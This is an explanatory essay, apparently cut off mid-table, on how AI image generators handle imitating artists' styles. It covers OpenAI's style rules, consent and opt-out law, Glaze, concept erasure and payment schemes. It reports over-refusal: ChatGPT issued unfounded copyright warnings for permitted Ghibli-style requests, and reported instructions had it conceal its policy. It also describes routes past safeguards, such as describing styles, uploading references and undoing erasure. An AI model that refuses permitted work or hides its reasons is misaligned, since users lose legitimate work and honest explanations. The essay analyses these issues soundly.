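OpenAI has used several cut-offs for which artists its image generators may imitate. Users first noticed them in the instructions ChatGPT followed when writing prompts for DALL·E 3, the image generator OpenAI released in fall 2023. OpenAI did not publish these instructions, so they are known only from users' reports. On October 7, 2023, the programmer and blogger Willison (2023) posted a version that ruled out artists whose last work was less than 100 years old, such as Picasso and Kahlo, but allowed Van Gogh and Klimt.

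Taylor quoted another version, which allowed artists, creative professionals and studios only if their latest work dated from before 1912, and gave Van Gogh and Goya as examples. Klimt passed the first test but would have failed this one, because he painted until his death in 1918.

Taylor took the 1912 rule to be about copyright, since work that old has almost certainly entered the public domain. But the rule matches copyright law only loosely, because American copyright had already expired on anything published before 1928 when DALL·E 3 came out, and copyright doesn't protect style. The rule makes more sense as a precaution against copying particular works. Picasso's heirs might sue if a request for his style produced something very close to *Guernica*, while nobody can sue over a Van Gogh imitation that comes very close to *The Starry Night*.

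OpenAI's published rule depends on whether the artist is alive. Jackson (2025), in *OpenAI Halts Studio Ghibli-Style Images Trend*, notes that the 2023 DALL·E 3 system card contained the same statement about living artists as the 2025 system card. The reported instructions were stricter because they barred imitating Kahlo, who died in 1954, which the published rule allows.

A rule that covers only living artists protects people who can lose commissions and refuse permission. It gives little weight to copyright, because it stops protecting an illustrator's style when she dies, even though her heirs may own the copyright in her pictures for another 70 years. It also requires developers to keep track of which artists have died.

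### Studio Ghibli

The craze for Studio Ghibli-style pictures in March 2025 soon tested OpenAI's rule. Users had ChatGPT redraw their own photographs in the studio's style, and Sam Altman did the same with his profile picture. GZERO Media reports that the White House joined in on March 28.

Hayao Miyazaki, who co-founded the studio and directed many of its best-known films, is alive, and Jackson quotes him calling AI-generated art "creepy stuff" in 2016 and saying he would never want to use it in his own work. He was talking about an earlier technology, but it's hard to imagine he would have agreed to this.

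Some users then got warnings that ChatGPT could not imitate the Ghibli style for copyright reasons, and Jackson's headline wrongly announced that OpenAI had halted the trend. The Decoder's *OpenAI blocks artist names in image prompts but allows studio styles* describes tests in which some requests produced a warning and others produced a picture. OpenAI then said that it still prevented images in the style of "individual living artists" but permitted "broader studio styles". The Decoder suspected that the language model was producing the warnings by itself, without any intentional restriction. If so, the warnings were over-refusals, and they misled users who took them as OpenAI's policy.

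The allowance for studios was a change in policy. Taylor's version of the DALL·E 3 instructions covered studios as well as artists, and UTS (2025), an Australian university, also reported that OpenAI's earlier models had refused both. OpenAI's stated reason for the change, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI outlines new image generation rules for ChatGPT*, was to allow creative work by fans.

OpenAI was relaxing other image rules at the time. In *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities*, Joanne Jang, who led work on model behavior there, defended the changes and attributed them partly to better technical tools for telling harmful requests from harmless ones. Willison (2025) quotes Jang's summary that OpenAI was moving away from "blanket refusals in sensitive areas" and toward preventing real-world harm. OpenAI nevertheless kept its blanket refusal to imitate living artists' styles.

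Developers have a decent case for treating a studio differently from a person. Hundreds of people may have shaped a studio's look, so imitating it doesn't single out one person's livelihood. A studio also has lawyers who can enforce the copyright in its characters. But a user whose request for "Hayao Miyazaki" is refused can get much the same picture by asking for "Studio Ghibli". An illustrator who trades under a studio name might also lose her protection for no good reason.

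Legal risk may also help explain the line. An expert quoted by GZERO Media thought that some courts might count it against a developer if a model's output was meant to replace a specific artist's work. The risk would be greatest for a model built and marketed to imitate one person. On that view, refusing requests that name individual artists helps the developer's fair use defense, and Miyazaki's feelings about his studio's style are irrelevant.

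### Does the living-artist rule still apply?

OpenAI has since released newer image models, and the documents about them don't make clear whether it still refuses to imitate living artists' styles. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026), from April, doesn't mention artists' styles. Neither does OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026), from September, or the help page for that model, OpenAI's *Images in ChatGPT*. System cards cover only selected risks, so OpenAI may have kept the rule or dropped it without saying so. The 2025 card had called the refusal a conservative approach for "this version" of the generator, which left open whether later versions would refuse too. The explicit statements from spring 2025 remain the best guide to the company's policy, but they don't establish what it is now.

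A related problem appeared in October 2026, when ChatGPT signed its imitations of New Yorker cartoons with the names of real cartoonists. The Daily Cartoonist's *AI Now Scraping Signatures As Well As Cartoonists’ Styles* (2026) credits the investigation to Andrew Deck of Nieman Lab, a publication about journalism. Nieman Lab documented the problem for more than a dozen professionals and reproduced it in its own tests, according to PCWPlus' *Az OpenAI egyszerűen nem találja a választ a ChatGPT plagizálására*. Landymore (2026) notes in *ChatGPT Caught Putting Signatures of Real Cartoonists on AI-Generated Comics* that the cartoonists had not given permission. TechSpot's *ChatGPT keeps signing fake New Yorker cartoons with real artists' names* adds that the output resembled published cartoons in content as well as style.

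The New Yorker is more like a studio than an individual, so the 2025 rule would presumably allow a request for its style. But the magazine's look comes from many cartoonists with their own styles and signatures, and a request for the magazine's style can produce an imitation of one of them. The false signature makes this worse, since a reader who sees the cartoon without its context has good reason to believe that the cartoonist drew it. The signature problem should be fairly easy to fix, because software can compare a signature with a list of names much more reliably than it can judge whose style a drawing resembles.

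### How a refusal works, and what it costs

A refusal in ChatGPT can happen at any of three points. The 2025 system card describes them in order:

1. The chat model reads the request and can decline to start the image generator.
2. If it does start the generator, classifiers check the prompt and any uploaded picture, and can block them before the generator draws anything.
3. After the generator has made the picture, other classifiers and a model trained on OpenAI's policies check the result and can withhold it.

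Each check can catch something that the others miss, but each can also block a request that the policy allows. OpenAI measured both kinds of error, first with only the second and third checks and then with the chat model's refusals added. It used three sets of prompts: one from human red teamers (people hired to try to get past the safeguards), one written by software, and one meant to reflect real use.

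| Prompts | Violating outputs without chat refusals | With them | Over-refusals without chat refusals | With them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human red teamers | 4.5% | 2.9% | 5.9% | 14.4% |
| Software | 3.1% | 2.5% | 10.1% | 17.0% |
| Real-world scenarios | 7.1% | 6.8% | 0.4% | 0.7% |

On the red teamers' prompts, the chat model's refusals cut violating outputs by 1.6 percentage points and raised over-refusals by 8.5 points. The red teamers were probing the edges of the rules, where mistakes are most likely. On the prompts meant to reflect real use, over-refusals rose by only 3 in every 1,000, and the benefit was equally small.

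OpenAI pooled these figures over all its image policies, including those on nudity, violence and extremism, and published no separate result for living artists, so none of them is an error rate for requests about style. A filter for artists' names would make its own kinds of mistake, such as confusing Steve McQueen, the living British film director, with the dead American actor of the same name. Such mistakes could be common because people often name artists in prompts.

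Over-refusal rates also can't show whether a rule is too broad, because they measure errors against the developer's policy. If ChatGPT refused to make a sketch in Greg Rutkowski's style for Rutkowski himself, the refusal would count as correct.

The April 2026 system card reports a test in which OpenAI generated 3,112 images from prompts designed to break its rules. OpenAI's grader judged that 685 of the images broke them. The image check caught 598 of these and the prompt check caught 529, including 60 that the image check had missed. The remaining 27 got past both. The September card reports that about 1% of such prompts led to a violating image that a user would have seen. Neither card gives an over-refusal rate, so an outsider can't tell how often the newer safeguards block requests that break no rule.

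Checking the finished picture works best for most of these policies because a violation is visible in it. Violations of a style rule are much less visible. A prompt check can look for "Rutkowski" in the text, but an image check would have to decide whether a misty castle looks more like his work than a dozen other fantasy painters' work. Frochte's results suggest that similarity scores often get this wrong. A style rule therefore depends heavily on the prompt check, which only works if the user types a name.

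### What a blocked name leaves open

The easiest alternative to naming an artist is describing the style. In the OpenAI forum thread *GPT 4o image generation Hitting the "content policies" restrictions on literally EVERYTHING*, a user had asked for a picture in the style of the photographer Alex Webb. Someone pointed out that Webb is a living artist, suggested describing the look with adjectives and photography terms, and gave a sample prompt about golden-orange sunlight in a dusty haze.

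Whether this defeats the rule depends on what the rule is for. The picture is made without using Webb's name, which would matter to someone like Hollie Mengert, whose main objection was to the use of her name. If the rule is meant to prevent pictures that look like Webb's, a good enough description may get around it, as descriptive tags can with music generators.

Blocking an artist's name also matters less to users who write long prompts, because the name changes their pictures less. Someone who describes the light, colors and brushwork at length may hardly notice that the name is missing.

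Uploaded pictures are a bigger gap. ChatGPT lets users upload an image and describe the changes they want, so they can supply an example of the style without naming anyone. *Back to Back with a Copy* used this method. To stop it, a developer would have to recognize whose picture the user had uploaded, and even then would often be unable to tell whether the user was the artist.

Uploads also let users imitate artists whose names a model wouldn't recognize. Waldman (2026), in *Tattoo artists beset by requests for unworkable AI pieces*, interviewed Justine Proulx, a tattooist in Winnipeg. About 90% of her clients were bringing in AI-generated designs that she couldn't tattoo, and some had made theirs by feeding her style into a model. These clients still wanted to hire her, but she had to explain why an imitation of her style wouldn't work on skin.

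The last gap is open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Their developers can't impose a filter on a copy running on someone else's computer, so a user ChatGPT refuses can use one of these models instead.

A refusal by one company probably still stops much of the casual use, because most people won't install a model or collect reference pictures to make a joke or a birthday card. It also keeps the artist's name out of prompts that users post next to their pictures, and so out of some search results. This addresses Rutkowski's worry that people looking for his work would find imitations. It probably does much less to protect his commissions, because a company that wants to avoid paying him has good reason to go to that trouble.

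### Removing a style from a model

A developer can go further and change the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, so that the artist's name no longer produces the style. The change remains in downloaded copies, and users have no separate filter to switch off.

The most direct way is to remove the artist's pictures from the training data and retrain the model. Verma and colleagues' threshold suggests that the developer could miss a few dozen pictures with little effect. But the developer could easily miss many more, as the thousands of pictures labeled just "Mossa" showed. Retraining a large model for each artist who asks would also cost far too much.

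*Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (2023), by Gandikota and colleagues, introduced a method that takes less computation, edits a trained model, and needs only the artist's name. The edit changes how the model predicts the noise it removes at each step.

1. Take a noisy picture and have the original model predict the noise twice, once with the artist's name as the prompt and once with no prompt.
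2. Subtract the second prediction from the first. The difference is what the name contributes.
3. Subtract that difference from the prediction with no prompt. This gives a target that points away from the style.
4. Train a copy of the model to predict this target whenever it receives the name.

The target is *N* − *s*(*A* − *N*), where *A* is the prediction with the artist's name, *N* is the prediction without it and *s* sets the strength of the change. A prediction consists of thousands of numbers. Suppose that for one point in the picture, *A* is 0.5, *N* is 0.2 and *s* is 1. The name contributes 0.3, so the target is 0.2 − 0.3, or −0.1. After enough training, typing the name steers the picture away from the artist's style.

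For artists' styles, the method changes only the layers that connect words to parts of the picture. This limits the damage to the rest of the model, but it also means the model mainly stops responding to the artist's name. It may still be able to draw the style if a user describes it.

The main side effect of erasing an artist's style is damage to other styles. Gandikota and colleagues acknowledge a trade-off between erasing something completely and leaving everything else intact. The damage is likely to be worst when the artist's work resembles that of many others. Training a model not to reproduce Rutkowski's misty light could also make it worse at imitating painters who never asked for removal, or at producing fantasy scenes in general. A developer that honored thousands of requests would have to check for this damage each time.

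The removal may also be incomplete. *Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods for Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2023) tested several such methods and recovered supposedly erased concepts from all of them without changing the edited weights. Developers can't recall copies of a model they have already released, and anyone can put a style back by fine-tuning.

### Alternatives to a flat refusal

The reported DALL·E 3 instructions told ChatGPT to replace the artist's name with three adjectives for the style, an artistic movement or era, and the artist's main medium. A request for a castle by Rutkowski might become a request for a digital painting of a misty, luminous, dramatic castle in the style of contemporary fantasy art. The user still gets a picture instead of just a refusal, but it is based on a description vague enough to fit many painters in the genre.

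Replacing an artist's name with a description of their style protects the artist less as the description gets more detailed, so three adjectives chosen by the developer are safer than a page of them chosen by the user. Taylor recommends "unbundling", in which a user asks ChatGPT to describe an artist's style and then puts the description in the prompt. Taylor argues that this leads to more original work because the user can change parts of the description. But a user who changes nothing and keeps adding detail may end up close to the original style.

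Willison's version of the instructions also told ChatGPT to say, without mentioning the policy, that it couldn't reference the artist. An honest explanation would be more useful. A user who knows that the artist is alive and that the model has substituted a general description can decide whether to accept the description or contact the artist.

Taylor also suggests blending styles, for example by combining Van Gogh's *The Starry Night* with Salvador Dalí's *The Persistence of Memory*. That blend would still have broken the 1912 rule because Dalí worked into the 1980s. A blend should look less like either artist's work and so be less likely to replace it. But blending living artists' styles uses two people's names without permission instead of one. If one artist's style dominates, the blend is also hard to tell from an ordinary imitation.

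Labels address deception but don't stop a model from imitating a style. OpenAI reports in its September 2026 system card that its pictures carry metadata in the standard C2PA format, which records where a file came from, and an invisible watermark called SynthID. These could help someone establish that ChatGPT drew a cartoon bearing a real cartoonist's signature, but they are much less useful to a reader who scrolls past without checking. They also identify the tool but not the artist whose style it imitated. A visible label might do more for artists' income, since people are less willing to pay for music they know AI made.

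Adobe Stock's policy applies when someone offers a picture for sale. A fan can use another company's generator to make a pumpkin in Yayoi Kusama's style for her kitchen wall, but she may not sell the picture on Adobe Stock if she used Kusama's name to make it. The policy therefore doesn't restrict private use and focuses on the pictures most likely to compete with artists for money. It also keeps artists' names out of titles and keywords, so a buyer who searches for an artist is less likely to find imitations.

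The ban on names in prompts is harder to enforce, because Adobe can see the picture and its keywords but not what the seller typed into another company's software. A seller who doesn't disclose the prompt runs little risk unless the picture is close enough to the artist's work for someone to notice. The policy also doesn't cover a game publisher that generates a Rutkowski-style cover for its own use, since that picture is never sold as stock.

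## Should artists have to opt out, or be asked first?

In spring 2025 OpenAI said its image generator would refuse to imitate any individual living artist, including artists who might have welcomed it. A developer that wants to follow each artist's wishes has to find out what they are, but most artists will never say. The developer could imitate those artists under an opt-out rule but not under an opt-in rule, so the choice of rule decides most cases.

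### What an artist can refuse

"Opting out" can mean several things. An artist may want to keep her works out of training, stop her name from working as a prompt, or keep recognizable imitations out of a model's output.

| What the artist wants | What the developer does | What can still happen |
|---|---|---|
| Her works kept out of training | Skips or deletes her pictures before training | The model learns her style from copies, or a user uploads one of her pictures |
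| Her name disabled as a prompt | Blocks or rewrites prompts that contain it | A user describes her style instead |
| Recognizable imitations kept out of the output | Compares each finished picture with her work | The check misses some imitations and blocks pictures by people who paint like her |

Suppose a fantasy illustrator has 300 paintings on her website, and a developer agrees to leave the site out of its training data. Her clients have posted 250 other pictures she drew for them, with her name in the captions. Verma and colleagues estimated that early versions of Stable Diffusion could imitate an artist after training on 112 to 241 of the artist's pictures, so the clients' copies might be enough for a model to imitate her.

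Even if the clients opted out too, the training data would contain fan art tagged with her name and reviews describing her misty light and tiny riders, so the model might still produce a rougher version of her style. Blocking her name in prompts wouldn't stop users from describing that style in detail, and only a check on the finished pictures deals with the imitation itself.

An artist can also care about only one of these requests. Hollie Mengert mostly minded the use of her name, so a promise to leave her drawings out of the next model would not have addressed her main complaint. Yet nearly all the laws and tools for opting out deal only with training.

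### Europe's opt-out for training

Article 4 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive allows anyone, including companies, to copy works for text and data mining if they have lawful access to them. Text and data mining means using software to find patterns in large amounts of material. The permission ends if the rights holder has expressly reserved the right to do this, for example in a machine-readable form for works online. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to identify and respect these reservations.

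The usual way to opt out is a file called robots.txt, which tells crawlers, the programs that collect web pages, what they may fetch from a site. But the directive doesn't name a format, and countries have written the rule into law differently. Lawenda (2026), in *Who sets the consent signal?*, notes that Poland requires a machine-readable format with metadata, while Slovakia's law doesn't mention form. A court in Amsterdam found a robots.txt file inadequate because it excluded only certain AI crawlers, while a court in Budapest accepted robots.txt as a valid objection in a case about a search engine.

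In the best-known dispute, the German photographer Robert Kneschke sued LAION, a nonprofit that built a free dataset of 5.85 billion image-text pairs. LAION had downloaded one of his photographs from a picture agency whose website stated in plain English that automated downloading was prohibited. A Hamburg court ruled for LAION in September 2024 under a separate exception for scientific research, but remarked that a ban in ordinary language might count as machine-readable.

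The appeals court also ruled for LAION in December 2025. It said that whether a plain-English sentence is a valid opt-out is disputed, and that the law doesn't require any particular technology. But it found that Kneschke had not shown that software could act on such a sentence in 2021, when LAION copied the picture. By that reasoning, the same sentence might be a valid opt-out today, since language models read plain English easily. The court also treated the agency's reservation as Kneschke's own, which would help artists who sell through agencies.

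Germany's Federal Court of Justice heard the case on September 3, 2026, as Deutschlandfunk's *Fotograf klagt am Bundesgerichtshof gegen KI-Training* (2026) reported. It will rule on December 17, according to Zeitgeistish's *Fotos für KI-Training* (2026).

A second case could settle whether the exception covers training generative models at all. A Hungarian publisher, Like Company, sued Google over its Gemini chatbot, and the Hungarian court put several questions to the Court of Justice of the European Union. Advocate General Szpunar, who advises the court, considers the questions about training inadmissible because nothing suggests that Google trained Gemini on the publisher's articles (Szpunar, 2026, *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*). He discusses them anyway, concluding that training involves copying, but he sees no conflict with the normal exploitation of works and no unreasonable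 harm to their owners. The judges don't have to follow him, and they may decline to answer the questions about training.

The EU's guidance on opting out is still incomplete. Its voluntary code of practice for AI developers, published in July 2025, commits signatories to respecting machine-readable opt-outs. The European Commission then began work on a list of accepted formats, which it plans to review at least every two years, according to CEPIC's *European Commission launches consultation on AI Act opt out protocols*. It had not published the list by October 2026, Lawenda reports. Meanwhile, it opened a broader copyright consultation, which ran until November 3, according to The Brussels Times' *EU probes copyright dilemmas from AI to live-event piracy in new consultation* (2026).

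Creative Commons, the nonprofit behind the licenses of the same name, responded to that consultation with *Key Issues* (2026), which argues that no agreed standard exists and that developers don't respect the existing tools. The nonprofit wants a standard and an EU registry of opt-outs. The industry blog Project DISCO argues that the Commission should not pick formats but leave that work to international standards bodies.

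### Britain drops its preferred option

The UK government proposed a similar rule in December 2024 and called it the preferred option. Of the 11,520 responses to its consultation, 3% supported the proposal. Many responses came from templates that campaigners had circulated, so the figure is a poor measure of public opinion, but the creative industries' strong opposition was clear. In March 2026, the government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) announced that an exception with an opt-out was no longer the preferred option. The government will not change copyright law until it is confident that the change would work.

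British law currently has an exception only for noncommercial research, so a company that trains a commercial model in Britain generally needs permission, which makes the system opt-in. But the large developers told the government that they train their main models elsewhere, usually in the United States.

The government also promised to review the tools that let creators control their work online. In a letter dated October 13 (House of Commons, *AI and copyright*, 2026), Caroline Dinenage, who chairs the parliamentary culture committee, was still asking when that review would appear. She also asked about a consultation on digital replicas that the government had scheduled for the summer.

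The March report argues that opt-outs are hard to evaluate because their effect depends on how many owners use them. If most owners opt out, developers can't collect enough material under the exception and have to buy licenses, much as they would without it. If few do, developers can use almost everything without a license. The government didn't know which would happen, but evidence from countries that already have the rule now suggests an answer.

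### How many websites opt out

In October 2026 Lawenda checked 3.4 million websites in Germany, Poland, the Czech Republic, Slovakia and Hungary for signals against AI training. The share that had one ranged from 0.70% in Germany to 3.82% in the Czech Republic. Most of the difference came from hosting companies rather than website owners. Shoptet, a Czech platform for online shops, had added an opt-out to its shops' files by default in late summer. Without Shoptet's standard file, the Czech rate would have been 0.84%.

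Default settings reached 60% to 95% of a platform's sites, while settings that owners had to switch on reached at most 2.1%. Squarespace, which many artists use for their portfolios, leaves its opt-out off by default, and only 0.19% of its live sites in the study used it.

These are websites of all kinds, and many of their owners, such as plumbers, have less reason to opt out than artists do. Some owners may also want AI systems to find them. But popular sites were far more likely to opt out (31.3% of the 131 German sites among the world's 10,000 most popular), which suggests that professional management matters. The study probably undercounts opt-outs somewhat, because its lists came from Common Crawl, an archive that misses sites blocking its crawler. In a random sample of Slovak sites, the opt-out rate was 4.30% rather than 2.94%.

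Even a painter who knows about robots.txt can edit it only on her own site. Greg Rutkowski's influence on Stable Diffusion came largely from ArtStation, which controls its own robots.txt. Crawlers can also ignore the file or check it too rarely. *Yes, But Not Always. Generative AI Needs Nuanced Opt-in* (Hutiri, Scheuerman and colleagues, 2026) cites research that found hundreds of millions of items with copyright or do-not-scrape notices in one large image dataset.

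Site owners have also had to list each AI crawler by name and keep the list current. On October 30, 2026, Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI backed a simpler signal. Site owners can add a few lines to robots.txt to tell every crawler not to use the site for training. The proposal is not an official standard, but it could become one in practice because all four companies have promised to support it by 2027 (Cooper, 2026, *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means*). Compliance is voluntary (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *Four AI firms back training opt-out token, but enforcement remains voluntary*). The signal covers only training, so it doesn't stop users from typing an artist's name or uploading her picture.

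### Registries and Media Manager

An opt-out attached to a website doesn't follow a picture when someone reposts it. The press technology group IPTC helped create a label that goes inside the image file, but many websites strip such information when people upload pictures. A registry could solve this by recording a fingerprint of the picture itself. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, a study of the idea funded by the European Commission found promise in technology that recognizes content even after someone has shared, reformatted or renamed it.

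The best-known private registry belongs to Spawning, a startup co-founded by the musician Holly Herndon. Spawning let artists search LAION's data for their pictures and mark them as off limits, and Stability AI agreed to honor these requests when training Stable Diffusion 3. By March 2023 the registry covered about 80 million images, most of them added through agreements with platforms such as ArtStation and Shutterstock rather than by artists searching for their own work. Default settings also produced more than 70% of the opt-outs that Lawenda found on Czech and Slovak websites, but no more than 20% of those in the other three countries.

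In 2023, OpenAI offered artists a form for removing pictures from future training data, but they had to submit each picture separately. In May 2024 it announced Media Manager, a tool that would let creators tell the company what they owned and whether it could use their work. OpenAI aimed to have the tool in place by 2025 but missed that target. If Media Manager was meant to recognize an artist's pictures wherever they appeared, that may explain the delay, since doing so is much harder than reading a file on a website.

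Registries generally apply to future training. They can't remove what a released model has already learned, and developers dislike rules that would require them to try to remove it. OpenAI told the UK government that if opt-outs could apply at any time, every new training run would need a legal review, in "a cycle of verification, removal, and retraining."

### Does Glaze work?

Some artists have stopped relying on developers' cooperation and alter their pictures before posting them. Glaze, a free program from the University of Chicago, makes changes that people barely notice but that alter the style a model detects. A model might process an altered charcoal portrait as if it were an abstract painting, so fine-tuning it on such pictures produces the wrong style.

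*Glaze* (Shan, Cryan and colleagues, 2023) reported that, in the original tests, the program disrupted imitation more than 92% of the time under normal conditions and more than 85% of the time when the imitator tried to counter it. More than 1,000 artists took part in the project's surveys.

Later tests were less encouraging. In *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI* (2024), Hönig, Rando and colleagues defeated Glaze and two similar tools with simple methods, such as adding noise to a picture and then upscaling it with ordinary software. *LightShed* (2025) trained a program to recognize and remove the alterations. The program detected pictures protected by Nightshade, a related tool from the Chicago team, with 99.98% accuracy, and the method also worked on Glaze.

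Glaze may still stop someone like Ogbogu Kalu, who had no wish to get around an artist's defenses and might have moved on to another artist. It offers little protection against a determined imitator, who can save the protected pictures and wait for a better tool to remove the protection. It also can't protect unaltered copies that are already online, which may include most of an established artist's work.

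### How Sora went from opt-out to opt-in

OpenAI released Sora 2, a video generator with its own social app, on September 30, 2025. Users needed a person's consent to put that person's likeness in a video, but they could use fictional characters unless the characters' owners asked OpenAI to block them. The app quickly filled with clips of characters from *South Park*, *SpongeBob SquarePants* and *Dragon Ball Z*. Studios and talent agencies told their clients to opt out, and lawyers predicted lawsuits, according to Cartoon Brew.

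Three days after the release, Sam Altman announced that owners would get control over their characters "similar to the opt-in model for likeness", including the power to rule out any use. OpenAI would try to share revenue with owners who allowed their characters to appear, though he said the payment model would take some trial and error. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *After successful Sora PR, Sam Altman switches from opt out* suggests that OpenAI planned the episode for publicity. That is hard to prove, but the company did get a week of famous characters and heavy press coverage before the stricter rule took effect.

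In December 2025 Disney agreed to license more than 200 characters for Sora and to invest $1 billion in OpenAI. In March 2026 OpenAI announced it was closing the Sora app, and the Disney deal ended too. OpenAI seems never to have published general terms for the revenue sharing Altman had promised, so an independent animator had no standard offer to accept.

Studios had several advantages that illustrators lack. Copyright covers SpongeBob, so a studio could threaten to sue over the videos themselves, whereas an illustrator usually has no claim over a new picture in her style. Software can also recognize SpongeBob much more reliably than it can an illustrator's brushwork. And a handful of studios control characters that millions of people want to use, so OpenAI could make its product more attractive with a few agreements, while an agreement with one illustrator would hardly change it.

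Altman said he wanted the same standard for everyone, so a cartoonist who owned her character could in principle have used the new controls. But his announcement concerned characters, not styles. Clients own many of the characters that an artist like Mengert draws, and she would have gained nothing for those characters unless the clients used the controls.

### Who should bear the cost of silence?

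The strict view is that using someone's work without asking is wrong, no matter how easy it is to opt out. UK Music, which represents the British music industry, told the government that consent "must be obtained, never assumed". Most of the other arguments are about cost.

An opt-out rule leaves artists to search for copies of their own work. If an illustrator had 500 pictures, each on ten websites, and spent five minutes dealing with each copy, she would need about 417 hours, or about ten weeks of full-time work. She would have to start again as new copies and new developers appeared. The Creators' Rights Alliance told the UK government that opting out large volumes of work would be "impossible" for individuals.

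An opt-in rule moves that burden to developers, and for general training it is so large that it favors companies that can buy entire catalogs. The UK report expects small developers to have more trouble than large ones replacing works they can't use. *The Battle for Data* (Biga, 2026), a policy brief that Meta paid for, defends the EU's opt-out because it doesn't require developers to license every item and it leaves owners some control.

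Biga adds that copyright still protects creators when a model produces something too close to their work. But that protection doesn't extend to style, so it does little to help artists who object to having their style imitated.

Both rules cause problems for artists who can't be found. With an opt-out, they lose control without knowing it, while an opt-in keeps their work out of the training data and might also exclude much of the material in smaller languages and from less commercial traditions. Lawenda raises a version of this concern about Czech, Slovak and Hungarian websites. Being left out is not always a loss, though, since many artists interviewed for *I Just Don't Want My Work Being Fed Into The AI Blender* (2026), a study of queer artists, explicitly did not want developers to include their art.

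The figures on defaults weaken the claim that silence means consent. On one platform, 95% of shops opt out because of a preset, while on another, where owners have to find a setting, only 0.19% of sites do. That difference can hardly reflect what the owners believe. For the same reason, silence under an opt-in rule does not prove objection. Some of the Swedish songwriters who never get around to approving songs for STIM's AI license would presumably have agreed to license them.

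Asking first would take much less work for name prompts than for training, because a developer would need to contact only the artists whose names it wants to offer, not the owner of every picture. If it wanted 10,000 names and spent five minutes on each, the requests would take about 830 hours, less than half a year's work for one person. An artist who could not be found would not be available by name. The developer could still train on a broad collection, and users could still ask for a misty castle. So the best practical argument for opt-out in training, that nobody can ask everyone, hardly applies to names.

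### Consent that depends on the use

Asking an artist for a single yes or no can also be too crude. She might enjoy seeing fans use her style for birthday cards but refuse to let a publisher use it for book covers. Hutiri and colleagues at Sony AI propose letting artists set conditions and checking them at each request. They call the default "opt-out", meaning that nobody's work or style is available until its owner agrees.

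In one design, an AI agent reads the prompt and identifies any artist or work it refers to. A second agent checks the request against a consent registry, which stores each owner's conditions. If the request meets them, the model generates the result and the system records the use, so that the owner can see it and perhaps get paid. Owners can change their conditions, set an end date or withdraw.

In the paper's example, a user asks for the song "Rolling in the Deep" in the voice of the musician Grimes. The terms Grimes set in the registry allow her voice with a user's own original material but not with other people's songs, so the system refuses and explains what the user could ask for instead. The request would have failed anyway, because the song's owners are not in the registry.

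An illustrator could use the same system to allow imitation of her style in private pictures, forbid it in advertising and rule out political subjects. This would be better than refusing all imitation, both for artists who want some of it and for users whose plans those artists would approve. But the paper describes a design without testing it, and leaves several difficulties unsolved.

The most serious problem for style is that requests for a genre don't need anyone's consent, so a user who describes the illustrator's work in detail without naming her would pass the check. The system would also depend on what users say they plan to do, and someone who promises to make a birthday card can sell the picture later. Co-owners such as Mengert and Disney might disagree. Hutiri and colleagues add that famous artists would probably benefit most, because users ask for the names they know. A registry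 that blocks requests for any artist not in it would also block requests for Monet, unless its operators made an exception for artists who died long ago.

### Namesakes, pseudonyms and false claims

Any system that acts on an artist's name must identify which person the name refers to. The British novelist who wrote *Cloud Atlas* and a British comedian who writes newspaper columns are both named David Mitchell. If the comedian agreed to let a model imitate his prose, a registry that stored only names would list the novelist as consenting too. A better registry would give each person a separate entry, linked to his or her published works, and the model would ask the user which David Mitchell they meant. If the user didn't answer, the safe course would be to apply the stricter of the two men's conditions.

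Pseudonyms raise the opposite problem, because one artist may work under several names and want to keep them separate. Many illustrators on sites such as Pixiv never publish their legal names. Anonymity can weaken a legal claim. When the EU's trademark office canceled a trademark on Banksy's *Flower Thrower* in 2020, it said that the artist would have trouble proving ownership of the picture while staying anonymous. A registry could ask for less proof, such as a code posted on the account where an illustrator has published her work for years. The code would show that she controls the account without revealing who she is.

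Some people would also lie. A stranger could register as Rutkowski and grant permission, perhaps to collect his fees, or a rival could block a competitor's name out of spite. False permission does more damage, because it can lead to thousands of imitations that nobody can recall, while a false refusal makes one name unavailable until someone corrects it. So it makes sense to accept refusals on little evidence and to ask for stronger proof before permitting imitation.

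Claims to a style itself need more caution. If artists could register "misty fantasy landscapes with tiny riders", the first to do so would control work that many other painters were making before her. Frochte's measurements suggest that even an honest claim would often cover somebody else's work. A registry can avoid most disputes over such claims by recording only names and particular works.

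## How could artists be paid for imitation of their style?

Suppose Greg Rutkowski allows imitations of his style, and a user pays a dollar to generate a picture of a castle with his name in the prompt. Copyright law doesn't set his share of that dollar, because the picture copies none of his paintings. The company has to decide what it is paying him for, and that choice may affect his income more than his percentage does.

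### Four reasons to pay

A company could pay Rutkowski because his paintings were in its training data, because software found that they had influenced the castle, or because the user typed his name. A government could instead charge AI companies a levy and divide it among artists, whether or not anyone had imitated them.

| Reason for payment | Who pays | What the payer has to know | How people could game it |
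|---|---|---|---|
| Inclusion in training data | The developer, once or for each new model | Which works it used and who owns them | Contributors upload many near-identical pictures; developers hide what they used |
| Measured influence on an output | The developer, usually from its revenue | The training data, the model and the output | Contributors submit copies of their works; developers adjust the model to lower the scores |
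| Use of the artist's name | The developer, or the user through a higher price | What users typed and which artist they meant | Users describe the style instead; artists run bots that request their own names |
| A general levy | AI companies, and indirectly their customers | The companies' revenue, and a rule for dividing the money | Companies assign AI revenue to other products; claimants inflate their output |

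If artists were paid for having their pictures in the training data, Rutkowski would receive the same amount as any other painter with equally many pictures there. If they were paid for their influence on an image, part of the money for a picture of a castle might go to people whose photographs of castles helped train the model. If they were paid when a prompt used their name, all the money could go to Rutkowski, and the company would need only a record of the prompt.

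But charging for artists' names gives developers a reason to steer users away from them. Suno's filter already responds to "taylor swift" with a list of genres. If Suno had to pay for names but not genres, the same filter would save it money, and users could still get roughly the song they wanted.

### Dividing the money by influence

Payment for influence avoids that problem in principle, because it doesn't depend on what the user typed. But it needs a rule for sharing credit when several artists contributed to one picture. The best-known rule is the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953. Each artist's share is the amount they add when the contributors join one at a time, averaged over every possible order.

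Suppose a model trained only on artist A's work would earn $60, one trained only on B's would earn $40, and one trained on both would earn $80. The model trained on both would earn $20 less than the other two combined because the artists' work overlaps.

| Order of joining | A adds | B adds |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | $60 | $80 − $60 = $20 |
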